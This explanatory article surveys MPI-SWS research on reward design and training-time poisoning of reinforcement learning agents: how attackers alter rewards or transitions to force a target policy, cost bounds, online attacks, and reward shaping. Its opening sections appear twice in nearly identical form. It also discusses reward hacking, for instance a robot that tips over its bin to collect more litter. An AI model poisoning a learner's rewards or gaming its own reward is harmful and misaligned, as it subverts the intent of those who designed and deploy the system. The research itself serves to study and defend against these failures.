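# Reward design and training-time poisoning of reinforcement learning agents: research at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems

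## The researchers and the problem they share

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Usually the person who wants the task done sets the reward, but it can also be set by a teacher who wants the agent to learn faster or an attacker who wants it to learn something else. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, have worked on both the teacher's problem and the attacker's since 2020, and the two problems share much of their mathematics.

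Most of the work comes from two groups at the institute. Adish Singla heads the Machine Teaching Group, which MPI-SWS now describes as working on machine teaching, educational technology and human creativity. Goran Radanovic heads the multi-agent systems group. According to his home page, he was previously a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard with David Parkes. Parkes had co-written two papers on a closely related problem in 2008.

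Amin Rakhsha, Radanovic, Rati Devidze and Singla wrote the first of the main attack papers, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), with Xiaojin Zhu of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. It shows how an attacker can force a chosen behaviour on an agent by altering its rewards or the way its environment responds. In a longer version by the same five people, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker can alter both at once. On the teaching side, Devidze, Radanovic, Parameswaran Kamalaruban and Singla looked for rewards that speed up learning and are still sparse enough for a person to read, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). Devidze was the first PhD student in Singla's group, and her thesis collects the reward design work.

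### States, policies and scores

Devidze's 2024 thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, retells an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An assistive robot rewarded for collecting garbage may learn to make garbage so that it can collect more. A small version of this example, with invented numbers, is enough to define the terms.

Suppose the room is either clean or littered. In a clean room, the robot can wait or tip over the bin. If it waits, there is a 10% chance that litter appears in that step, and if it tips over the bin, the room is certain to become littered. In a littered room, the robot can collect the litter or ignore it. If it collects the litter, the room becomes clean, and if it ignores it, there is a 10% chance that a person clears it up in that step. Collecting litter earns a reward of 1, and every other action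 earns 0.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state. The robot has two states and two actions per state, so it has four deterministic policies.

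To compare policies we need a single number for each. The 2020 attack paper uses the long-run average reward per step:

ρ(π) = Σₛ μ(s) · R(s, π(s))

Here μ(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s when it follows π. A robot that waits and collects spends an average of ten steps in a clean room for every one in a littered room, so its score is 1/11 (about 0.09). A robot that tips and collects alternates between the two states and scores 0.5. An optimal policy is one that no other policy outscores, and under this reward the optimal policy is to tip and collect.

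Averages suit tasks with no end, such as managing an inventory. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use discounting instead. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and add up the results. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The longer paper by Rakhsha and colleagues covers both conventions with one definition of the score. It multiplies the discounted total by 1 − γ, which turns that 10 back into 1, and uses γ = 1 for the average. The formula above then holds in both cases, but μ(s) counts discounted visits when γ is below 1.

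### Attacks before and after learning

A test-time attack targets an agent after it has finished learning. The attacker typically adds noise to what the agent observes, such as a camera image, so that its neural network picks a bad action. The policy doesn't change, so without the noise the agent would act as before.

A training-time attack, or poisoning, alters what the agent learns from and so changes the policy it learns. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) contrast poisoning with test-time attacks, using image and spam classifiers as examples. In a test-time attack, the attacker changes a few pixels of a stop sign so that a trained classifier reads it as a yield sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker sends specially written emails to a spam filter that keeps adapting, until its threshold has moved far enough to let certain spam through. They consider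 poisoning the harder problem for the attacker, who has to predict how the learning algorithm will respond to the altered data.

The MPI-SWS papers are about poisoning. The attacker has a target policy in mind, written π†, and wants the agent to arrive at it by its own ordinary learning. When only the rewards change, the problem is to find a new reward function R̂, as close as possible to the original R̄, that makes the target policy best:

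minimise cost(R̂, R̄), subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

The scores in the constraint use the new reward R̂. The margin ε is the amount by which the target policy must outscore every rival. Without it, the target could tie for first place, and the agent could choose the other policy. The cost measures how much the rewards have changed, and the attacker wants it low because small changes are harder to notice.

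The problem has the same form whether the person solving it means well or not. Suppose the robot's owner wants it to wait and collect, with a margin of 0.05, and is willing to change only the reward for tipping the bin. If tipping carries a fine of x, the tipping policy scores (1 − x)/2, and the owner needs this to be at most 1/11 − 0.05. A fine of 0.92 is enough. An attacker who wants the bin tipped, with the same margin, needs (1 − x)/2 to be at least 1/11 + 0.05, and so cuts the fine from 0.92 to 0.71. Both solve the same kind of inequality, with the target policies swapped.

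### Where the problem came from

The benevolent version of the problem is older. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) started from everyday incentives, such as a teacher's gold stars, extra television for a child who comes straight home, and a firm's discounts. In their model, an interested party cannot dictate the agent's actions but can add incentives to its rewards, up to a budget. The party looks for the policy it values most among those it can induce within the budget. Finding that policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable load under a weight limit.

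Fixing the target policy in advance makes the problem much easier. A companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), finds the cheapest incentives that make a given policy strictly best by using a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The program includes a slack ε that plays the same role as the margin in later work, but it applies to the value of each action in each state rather than to the score of a whole policy. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) develops this fixed-policy version further and tests it on a simulated advertising network.

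The incentives in the 2008 papers could not be negative, and they were measured by the expected payout to an agent that follows the target policy. In the MPI-SWS work, the attacker may raise or lower rewards, and the measure is the size of the change. Zhang and Parkes mostly assumed that the agent's preferences are unknown, and had the interested party infer them by offering incentives and watching the response. Rakhsha and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the original MDP, which makes the task easier.

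A footnote in the linear programming paper explains why it matters that rewards attach to actions. Zhang and Parkes attached rewards only to states, which makes some policies impossible to induce. With two states and the actions "stay" and "move", for example, staying can be optimal in both states only if the two are equally valuable. The agent is then indifferent, and no reward can make it strictly prefer to stay. When rewards can also depend on the action, any policy can be induced by rewarding its action in each state and nothing else. The MPI-SWS papers use this setting, so an attacker who can change the rewards freely always has a solution, and the remaining question is how large the changes must be.

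The work also grew out of machine teaching, which Zhu and colleagues describe as machine learning in reverse. The teacher already knows the model the student should learn, and looks for the training data that will produce it with the least effort. In their simplest example, a student tries to locate a threshold between 0 and 1. With randomly chosen labelled points, the student needs on the order of 1,000 to get within 0.001 of the threshold. If the student can choose which points to have labelled, it needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to provide only two, one just on each side of it.

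In the general form, the teacher minimises the student's remaining error plus a penalty for the data used, given the student's learning algorithm. The same formula describes poisoning if the teaching set is replaced with a tampered data set, so the overview treats poisoning as a special case. It classifies teaching problems by whether the teacher is friendly or adversarial and whether the student is a human or a machine, among other things. For a reinforcement learner, rewards can serve as the teaching material. Rakhsha and colleagues call poisoning mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher, but add that machine teaching researchers had not properly understood how to design an environment that teaches a target policy.

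I would not want to push the equivalence too far.

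## The researchers and the problem they share

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The person who wants the task done usually sets it, but a teacher may set it to help the agent learn faster, or an attacker may set it to make the agent learn something else. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany, have worked on both the teacher's problem and the attacker's since 2020, and the two share much of their mathematics.

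Most of the work comes from two groups at the institute. Adish Singla heads the Machine Teaching Group, which MPI-SWS now describes as working on machine teaching, educational technology and human creativity. Goran Radanovic heads the multi-agent systems group. He was previously a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard with David Parkes, according to his home page. Parkes had co-written two papers on a closely related problem in 2008.

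Amin Rakhsha, Radanovic, Rati Devidze and Singla wrote the main attack paper, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), with Xiaojin Zhu of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. It shows how an attacker can force a chosen behaviour on an agent by altering its rewards or the way its environment responds. The same five people then wrote a longer version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, in which the attacker can alter both at once. The work on teaching includes *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), in which Devidze, Radanovic, Parameswaran Kamalaruban and Singla looked for rewards that speed up learning and are still sparse enough for a person to read. Devidze was the first PhD student in Singla's group, and her thesis collects the reward design work.

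### States, policies and scores

That thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), retells an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. An assistive robot rewarded for collecting garbage may learn that it can earn more by making garbage first. A small version of this example, with invented numbers, is enough to define the terms.

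Suppose the room is either clean or littered. In a clean room, the robot can wait or tip over the bin. If it waits, litter appears by itself in one step out of ten. If it tips over the bin, the room always becomes littered. In a littered room, the robot can collect the litter, which leaves the room clean, or ignore it, in which case a person clears it up in one step out of ten. Collecting litter earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0.

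This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A policy π is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. With two states and two actions in each, the robot has four deterministic policies.

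Comparing policies takes a single number for each, its score. Rakhsha and colleagues first used the long-run average reward per step:

ρ(π) = Σₛ μ(s) · R(s, π(s))

Here μ(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s if it follows π. A robot that waits and collects spends, on average, ten steps in a clean room for every one in a littered room, so it scores 1/11, or about 0.09. A robot that tips and collects alternates between the two states and scores 0.5. An optimal policy is one that no other policy outscores, and under this reward the optimal policy is to tip the bin.

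Averages suit tasks that continue indefinitely, such as managing an inventory. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use discounting instead. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and add up the results. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The longer paper by Rakhsha and colleagues uses one definition of the score for both conventions. It multiplies the discounted total by 1 − γ, so the 10 in this example becomes 1, and it uses γ = 1 to denote the average. The formula above holds in both cases, with μ(s) counting discounted visits when γ is below 1.

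### Attacks before and after learning

In a test-time attack, someone tries to make an agent misbehave after it has finished learning. The attacker typically adds noise to what the agent observes, such as a camera image, so that its neural network picks a bad action. The attack doesn't change the policy, so without the noise the agent would act as before.

A training-time attack, or poisoning, changes what an agent learns from, so that it learns a different policy. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) use classifiers to show how this differs from a test-time attack. A test-time attacker might change a few pixels of a stop sign so that a trained classifier reads it as a yield sign. Someone poisoning a spam filter that keeps adapting might send it specially written emails until its threshold has moved far enough to let certain spam through. They consider poisoning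 the harder problem because the attacker has to work out how the learning algorithm will respond to the altered data.

The MPI-SWS attack papers are about poisoning. The attacker has a target policy in mind, written π†, and wants the agent to arrive at it by its own ordinary learning. When only the rewards change, the problem is to find a new reward function R̂, as close as possible to the original R̄, that makes the target policy best:

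minimise cost(R̂, R̄), subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

The scores in the constraint use the new reward R̂. The number ε is the margin by which the target policy must outscore every other policy. Without it, the target could tie with another policy, and the agent could choose that one instead. The cost measures how much the new reward differs from the original, and the attacker wants it low because small changes are harder to notice.

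The problem is the same whether or not the person solving it means well. In the robot example, the owner wants the robot to wait and collect, with a margin of 0.05, and is willing to change only the reward for tipping the bin. If tipping carries a fine of x, the tipping policy scores (1 − x)/2, and the owner needs this to be at most 1/11 − 0.05. A fine of 0.92 is enough. An attacker who wants the bin tipped, with the same margin, solves the same kind of inequality with the target policies swapped. The tipping policy must now score at least 1/11 + 0.05, so the attacker cuts the fine from 0.92 to 0.71.

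### Where the problem came from

Zhang and Parkes (2008) studied an older, benevolent version of the problem in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*. They started from everyday incentives, such as a teacher's gold stars, extra television for a child who comes home after school, and a firm's discounts. In their model, an interested party cannot dictate the agent's actions but can add incentives to its rewards, up to a budget. The party looks for the policy it values most among those it can induce within the budget. Finding this policy is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. The proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable load under a weight limit.

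Fixing the target policy in advance makes the problem much easier. A companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), gives a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, for finding the cheapest incentives that make one given policy strictly best. The program includes a slack ε that plays the role of the later margin but applies to the value of each action in each state, not to whole-policy scores. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) develops the fixed-policy version further and tests it on a simulated advertising network.

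Zhang and Parkes did not allow negative incentives, and they minimised the expected payout to an agent that follows the target policy. The attacker in the MPI-SWS work may raise or lower rewards, and minimises the size of the change. The two approaches also differ in what the person setting the rewards knows. Zhang and Parkes expected the agent's own preferences to be unknown in most situations, and had the interested party infer them by offering incentives and watching the response. Rakhsha and colleagues make the attacker's task much easier by assuming full knowledge of the original MDP.

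A footnote in the linear programming paper explains why it matters that rewards attach to actions. Zhang and Parkes attached rewards only to states, which makes some policies impossible to induce. Consider two states and the actions "stay" and "move". Staying can be optimal in both states only if they are equally valuable, but then the agent is indifferent between staying and moving, so no reward can make it strictly prefer to stay in both. When rewards can also depend on actions, every policy can be induced by a reward function that rewards only that policy's action in each state. The MPI-SWS papers use this setting, so an attacker who can change the rewards freely can always induce the target policy, and the only question is how much they must change the rewards.

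This work also grew out of machine teaching, which reverses the usual order of machine learning. The teacher already knows the model the student should learn, and looks for the training data that will produce it with the least effort. The simplest example in the overview by Zhu and colleagues is a student trying to locate a threshold between 0 and 1. The student needs on the order of 1,000 random labelled points to get within 0.001 of the threshold, but only about 10 if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to provide only two points, one just on each side of it.

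The same optimization problem describes poisoning when tampered data replaces the teaching set, so the overview treats poisoning as a special case of teaching. It sorts teaching problems along several dimensions, including whether the teacher means to help or harm the student and whether the student is a human or a machine. When the student is a reinforcement learner, the rewards can be the teaching material.

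The teacher's and the attacker's different intentions do lead to some mathematical differences, though. The teacher in the reward design work picks targets that are already optimal for the original task, while an attacker's target can be anything. Another difference, as Devidze points out, is that attacks keep the change to the rewards small, whereas reward shaping (the established practice of adding rewards to help an agent learn) is meant to make learning fast. She considers it an open question how minimally altered rewards affect how quickly an agent reaches the target.

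### Why it is enough to check the neighbours

The constraint in the shared problem contains one inequality for every rival policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| − 1 rival policies. The attack paper's two test environments each have two actions. The first has four states, which gives 15 inequalities, and the second has nine, which gives 511. For timing runs, Rakhsha and colleagues extended the first environment to 100 states, which gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inequalities, too many for any solver to process.

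They avoid this problem by checking only neighbour policies, which differ from the target policy in just one state. There are |S|(|A| − 1) of these, which gives 4, 9 and 100 in the three environments. This is enough because, by a lemma, the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by the margin ε if and only if it beats every neighbour by ε.

A target that beats every rival also beats its neighbours, since neighbours are rivals too. The proof of the converse starts from the gap between the target's score and a neighbour's. This gap equals the share of time the neighbour spends in the state where they differ, multiplied by the advantage of the target's action over the neighbour's action there. So if the target beats all its neighbours, its action is better than any alternative in every state, assuming the agent follows the target afterwards. The gap between the target and any rival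 is a weighted sum of these same advantages, so it is positive too.

That makes the target the unique optimum but does not yet show that every rival trails it by at least ε. If a rival differs from the target in several states, switching to the target's action in at least one of them improves the rival, because the target scores higher. Repeating this never lowers the score and eventually leaves a policy that differs from the target in only one state. That policy is a neighbour, so it trails the target by at least ε, and the original rival must trail by at least as much.

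The argument holds only if every policy visits every state. If the agent never reached some state under the target policy, a neighbouring policy that differed only in that state would score the same, so the target could not beat it by any margin. The test environments meet this condition because the agent lands in a random state with probability 0.1, whatever it does. A task with dead ends or irreversible steps would not meet it.

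### Poisoned rewards and badly specified ones

Devidze uses the robot that tips over its bin as an example of "reward hacking", where the best policy under the designer's reward is not the one the designer wanted. In the numerical version, the designer never thought of tipping and so set no penalty for it. An attacker who cuts an existing penalty from 0.92 to 0.71 gets the same policy from the same robot. In both cases, the agent competently optimizes the wrong reward.

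A better learner does not protect against either problem. In the 2020 paper's analysis of poisoning, the less reward a learner forgoes while learning, the tighter the bound on how often it departs from the attacker's policy.

Poisoned rewards and badly specified rewards differ in how they relate to the right reward. A poisoned reward is an altered version of a true reward, which can still be used to judge the agent, and the attacker keeps the two close to avoid being noticed. A designer who specifies a task badly may never have written down the right reward, and nothing keeps the specified reward close to it. A defence based on reasoning about what an attacker would have changed doesn't work in this case, because there is no attacker.

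## Forcing a policy by poisoning rewards and transitions

In the environment poisoning papers, the attacker knows the full original MDP but not the agent's learning algorithm. Rakhsha and colleagues assume only that the agent is good at finding high-scoring policies, because the attack changes which policy scores highest.

The attacks target both offline and online agents. An offline agent computes an optimal policy from a full description of the task, so the attacker alters the description once, before the agent sees it. An online agent has no such description and learns from experience, so the attacker sits between the agent and the environment and can alter each reward, or each next state, as it arrives.

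### What an attack costs

To price joint attacks on rewards and transitions, Rakhsha and colleagues give each action in each state a cost in their longer paper:

cost(s, a) = Cᵣ · |R̂(s, a) − R̄(s, a)| + Cₚ · Σₛ′ |P̂(s, a, s′) − P̄(s, a, s′)|

As before, bars mark the original version and hats the poisoned one. The weights Cᵣ and Cₚ determine how much changes to rewards and transitions add to the attack cost. Setting one of them to infinity gives the separate attacks of the 2020 paper. A norm then combines the costs of all state-action pairs into a single number, which can be their sum, their maximum or something in between. Offline attacks usually use the maximum. For online attacks, the sum over time matters more because the attacker incurs a cost at every step.

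The attacker minimises this cost while making the target policy beat each of its neighbours by the margin ε. No transition probability may fall below a small fraction of its original value, so that every policy still visits every state.

An invented one-state example shows how the choice of norm for measuring an attack matters. Action a has reward 1, action b has reward 0, and the attacker wants the agent to choose b with a margin of 0.1. With one state, a policy's score is the reward of its action, so the attacker has to shift the difference between the two rewards by 1.1. Changing both rewards by 0.55 lowers a to 0.45 and raises b to 0.55. Changing only a requires lowering it to −0.1. A norm that takes the largest single change gives 0.55 for the first attack and 1.1 for the second, while a norm that sums the sizes of the changes gives 1.1 for both.

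For larger tasks, Rakhsha and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the cost of the best attack. When only rewards change, both bounds depend on this quantity:

χ(s, a) = max(0, [ρ(π′) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ′(s))

π′ is the neighbour policy that takes action a in state s, and μ′(s) is the share of time it spends in that state. The numerator is the neighbour's score minus the target's, plus the margin. Both scores and μ′(s) are measured in the original task. Dividing by μ′(s) makes the required change larger in states the agent rarely visits under π′, because a reward there has little effect on the score.

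The upper bound comes from lowering the reward of every non-target action by χ and leaving the target's rewards unchanged. The lower bound is α/2 times the largest χ, where α measures how similar the consequences of different actions are. α equals 1 if every action in every state leads to the same distribution of next states, and 0 if some pair of actions has no possible next state in common. In the one-state example, χ is 1.1 and α is 1, so the bounds on the largest change are 0.55 and 1.1, and the even split reaches the lower bound. In the two test environments, α is 0.1, so the upper bound is 20 times the lower bound.

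The bounds for joint attacks also depend on the cost weights for rewards (Cᵣ) and transitions (Cₚ), and on how much the states differ in value. To make an action less attractive, the attacker can lower its reward or make it lead more often to the least valuable state. Moving a probability q from one state to another adds 2qCₚ to the attack cost, because one entry falls by q and another rises by q. It lowers the value of the action by γq times the difference in value between the two states. With the weights used in the experiments (Cᵣ = 3 and Cₚ = 1), this adds less to the attack cost than a reward cut with the same effect whenever the discounted difference in value exceeds 2/3. The attack behind the upper bound changes transitions where that adds less to the attack cost, and lowers rewards to achieve the rest of the reduction in value.

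### Why transitions are harder to poison

If the attacker changes only rewards, how often each policy visits each state stays the same, so the attacker can calculate it in advance. Each policy's score is then a weighted sum of the new rewards with known weights, so every constraint is linear. Minimising a norm under linear constraints is a convex problem, so standard solvers can find a global optimum. A solution always exists because rewards here depend on the action taken.

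Changing the transitions also changes how often each policy visits each state. The constraints now contain products of unknown visit frequencies and unknown transition probabilities, so the problem is no longer convex in general.

The transition-poisoning problem may also have no solution. A policy's score is an average of rewards, so if every reward is the same, every policy gets the same score whatever the transitions are. The attack also fails if the rewards differ by less than the margin. In the one-state example, the attacker can't change the transitions to any effect because there is nowhere else to send the agent. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the attack is guaranteed to succeed if, roughly, there is a state bad enough that being sent there outweighs whatever the agent gains by departing from the target policy.

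### Attacking an agent while it learns

An online attacker can solve the offline problem first, then feed the agent rewards and next states drawn from the poisoned task. The attack's guarantee depends on the agent's regret, the reward it loses over time compared with following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step falls towards zero. The attacker's target is the best policy in the poisoned task, so a no-regret learner departs from it in a shrinking share of steps.

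The attack cost may not fall with it. In the one-state example, the even split has a cost of 0.55 at every step, even when the agent chooses b as intended. The one-sided attack has a cost of 1.1, but only when the agent chooses a. If the agent chooses a 100 times in 10,000 steps, the total cost is 5,500 for the even split and 110 for the one-sided attack. If it chooses a 1,000 times in a million steps, the one-sided attack's average cost per step falls from 0.011 to 0.0011, while the even split's stays at 0.55.

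This is why the online attacks don't change the rewards and transitions of the target policy's actions. The restriction raises the largest change the attacker must make but lets the average change fall. A larger margin tightens the bound on how often the agent deviates but requires larger changes to punish each deviation.

The restriction also simplifies the computation. The target policy's visits and values no longer change, so the attacker can calculate them beforehand, and even the joint problem becomes convex. It splits into a separate small problem for each non-target action in each state. If the attacker changes only rewards, the optimal attack lowers the reward for each of these actions by exactly χ, whichever norm the attacker uses.

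### Results on two small tasks

Rakhsha and colleagues used two test environments, a four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task. In the chain, the agent can move left or right, and the target policy is always to move right. Two states have a reward of 0.5 and one has a reward of −0.5. The researchers varied the fourth state's reward from −5 to 5 and the margin from 0 to 1.

In the offline tests, joint attacks could succeed with much smaller changes than attacks on rewards or transitions alone. Attacks that could alter rewards were always feasible, though they needed larger changes as the margin rose. In the chain, transition-only attacks became infeasible above a margin of 0.75 for discounted rewards, and the 2020 paper gives 0.85 for average rewards. Both limits come from an approximate search, so a better solver might raise them somewhat.

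On the 100-state chain, the reward-only attack took 0.61 seconds to compute and the joint attack took 273.20 seconds. Leaving the target's actions untouched cut the joint attack's computing time to 1.27 seconds.

The online tests used a margin of 0.1 and attacked two learning algorithms. For average rewards, the victim was UCRL, which has a no-regret guarantee. For discounted rewards, it was Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. Attacks that left the target's actions alone forced both agents onto the target policy at low cost. Without that restriction, the total attack cost grew in proportion to time, as in the one-state example. The average cost and the share of wrong actions kept falling against UCRL. They levelled off against Q-learning because that agent was set to try random actions at a constant rate, and the attacker had to keep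 punishing them.

### How mild the conditions are

Rakhsha and colleagues conclude in the abstracts of both papers that an attacker can "easily succeed" in teaching any target policy under mild conditions. "Easily" is fair for reward poisoning in their setting, since a solution always exists and a computer finds it in under a second. But I would not call the conditions mild, because the attacker has a perfect model of a small task and may change any reward by any amount. The researchers list larger environments and less informed attackers as future work.

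*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) drops the last of these assumptions and limits each reward change to at most Δ. A limit can make an attack impossible. In the one-state example, an attacker who can change each reward by at most 0.5 can make a and b equal but cannot reverse their order.

They attack a Q-learning agent. Changing every reward by at most Δ eventually shifts the agent's estimate of an action's long-run value by at most Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker can lower one action's estimate and raise another's by this amount, so if the best action leads the attacker's choice by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ) in some state, the attack can't succeed in the long run. They also construct an attack that works whenever Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest lead the attacker has to overturn.

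In the five-state chain, with γ = 0.9, the attack is impossible if the limit is below 0.0069 and guaranteed to be possible if it is above 0.132. The safe range is small compared with the penalty of 0.1 for each move and the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The theory doesn't cover limits between the two thresholds, but in the experiments a limit of 0.1 was enough for the attack to work.

They also show how much an attacker gains by watching the agent learn. The attacks by Rakhsha and colleagues are non-adaptive, so the change to a reward depends only on what happens in the environment. An adaptive attacker also sees the agent's current value estimates, and can use rewards to steer it towards states where it still has to learn the target action. With a limit of 0.2, a non-adaptive attack left the agent with a policy other than the target for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. With a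 limit of 1, an adaptive attack reduced this to about 30 steps. The larger limit matters, because at 0.1 adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

### Attackers who do not know the task

The assumption that the attacker knows the environment matters less than one might expect, at least in small tasks. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who doesn't know the rewards, the transition probabilities or which algorithms the victims use. The victims are a series of agents that learn the same task one after another, such as virtual assistants learning from their users.

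The attacker uses the early agents to explore. It replaces their rewards with a coin flip between 0 and 1, whatever the agent does. An agent that reliably finds good policies then has to try every action before it can be confident that none is better than the rest. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions. It then works out which tasks are consistent with the data, and lowers the rewards of non-target actions by enough to make the target policy the best one in all of those tasks. From then on, it uses this same attack on every new agent.

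The number of agents used for exploration grows only logarithmically with the total number of agents, so their share of the attack cost approaches zero as the total grows. For each later deviation, the attack cost exceeds the bound for a fully informed attacker by at most a chosen amount m. A smaller m requires more exploration.

This theorem covers finite tasks in which every policy visits every state. It also requires many no-regret learners for the attacker to practise on, so it does not apply to a single agent that learns once. The attacker must also know the list of states and actions, the discount factor and where episodes start. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) argue that the underlying MDP is hard to know for large tasks. They propose a poisoning method that does not need this knowledge and is designed for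 deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy.

### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

All the theorems so far concern tabular tasks, where the agent learns about each action in each state separately. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study linear MDPs, where it doesn't. In a linear MDP, a list of numbers called features describes each state-action pair, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

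r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

The features φ are fixed and the agent learns the weights θ. Transition probabilities are also linear in the features. When the agent learns about one action, it now also learns something about every action with overlapping features.

They call a task attackable if, against any no-regret learner, the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They test for this by solving a convex program to find new weights θ† that give the target policy's actions the largest possible lead ε* over the alternatives in every state the policy visits. The new weights must leave the rewards of the target policy's actions unchanged, for the same reason as in the online attacks above, and must stay within a size limit. The task is attackable if and only if ε* is positive.

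A variation on the one-state example shows how shared features can make ε* negative. Suppose that action a has a reward of 1 and the target action, b, has a reward of 0.5. In a tabular task, the attacker lowers the reward for a to 0.4 and leaves the reward for b unchanged. Now suppose that both actions share a single feature, with the value 1 for a and 0.5 for b, so the weight is 1. Keeping the reward for b unchanged keeps the weight at 1, which also keeps the reward for a at 1. The target's reward therefore stays 0.5 below that of a under any change the program allows.

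The attacker could still tell the agent that a gave a reward of 0.4, whatever the linear formula implies. But this won't mislead an agent for long if it fits a single weight to all its data. Suppose it has chosen b 10,000 times and seen 0.5 each time, and has chosen a 100 times and seen 0.4 each time. The least-squares estimate of the weight is about 0.98, so the agent predicts 0.98 for a and 0.49 for b, and goes back to a. Because the true rewards for b also inform the agent's estimate for a, the attacker would have to falsify those too, and so intervene at every step. A tabular agent has no such protection, because its estimate for a comes only from the times it chose a.

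Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such tasks intrinsically robust because the protection doesn't require a learning algorithm designed to resist attacks. They prove that an attacker can't mislead LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs, with little poisoning, but the proof doesn't show that every other learner would be equally safe. Tabular tasks are the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. The attacker can then change each reward independently, and the only remaining obstacle is a limit on the size of the changes, as in the work by Zhang and colleagues.

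The experiments use three simulated control tasks: a two-legged running robot, a car in a valley and a pendulum. None of these is naturally a linear MDP, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear. Different training runs produced different features, and the convex program classed some of the resulting versions as attackable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 of each per task and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes, trying for instance to make the robot run backwards. The agent adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97% to 100% of the cases classed as attackable, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of those classed as robust.

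The predictions are good, but they are more about the learned features than the tasks. The same running robot was attackable with one set of features and robust with another, and the researchers note that their guarantee may not carry over to the original environment. The classification is also sensitive to errors in the features. In a separate test on synthetic tasks, even a little noise in the features could often reverse it, whereas moderate noise in the reward weights rarely did unless ε* was close to zero.

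## Designing rewards that are informative and sparse

Unlike an attacker, a teacher can change the reward openly and mainly wants the agent to learn the right policy quickly. Devidze and colleagues consider tasks in which the agent receives a reward only at the goal. Such rewards are easy to specify but slow to learn from, and in the worst case the learning time grows exponentially with the delay before the reward.

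An invented corridor with three states in a row shows the problem. The agent can move left or right. Moving right in state 3 finishes the task and earns 10. Every other move earns 0, and moving left in state 1 leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. A Q-learning agent wanders until it happens to finish, and that first success changes only its estimate for state 3. It needs a second pass to learn anything about state 2, and a third for state 1.

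Rewarding progress, the obvious remedy, can change the optimal policy. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step right from state 2. Finishing from there is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. But the agent can also step back from state 3 and collect the bonus again every second step, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the optimal policy is now to go back and forth between states 2 and 3 forever.

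Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm made this mistake when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their 1998 paper in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which bonuses are safe. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for a move from s to s′ as follows:

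R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

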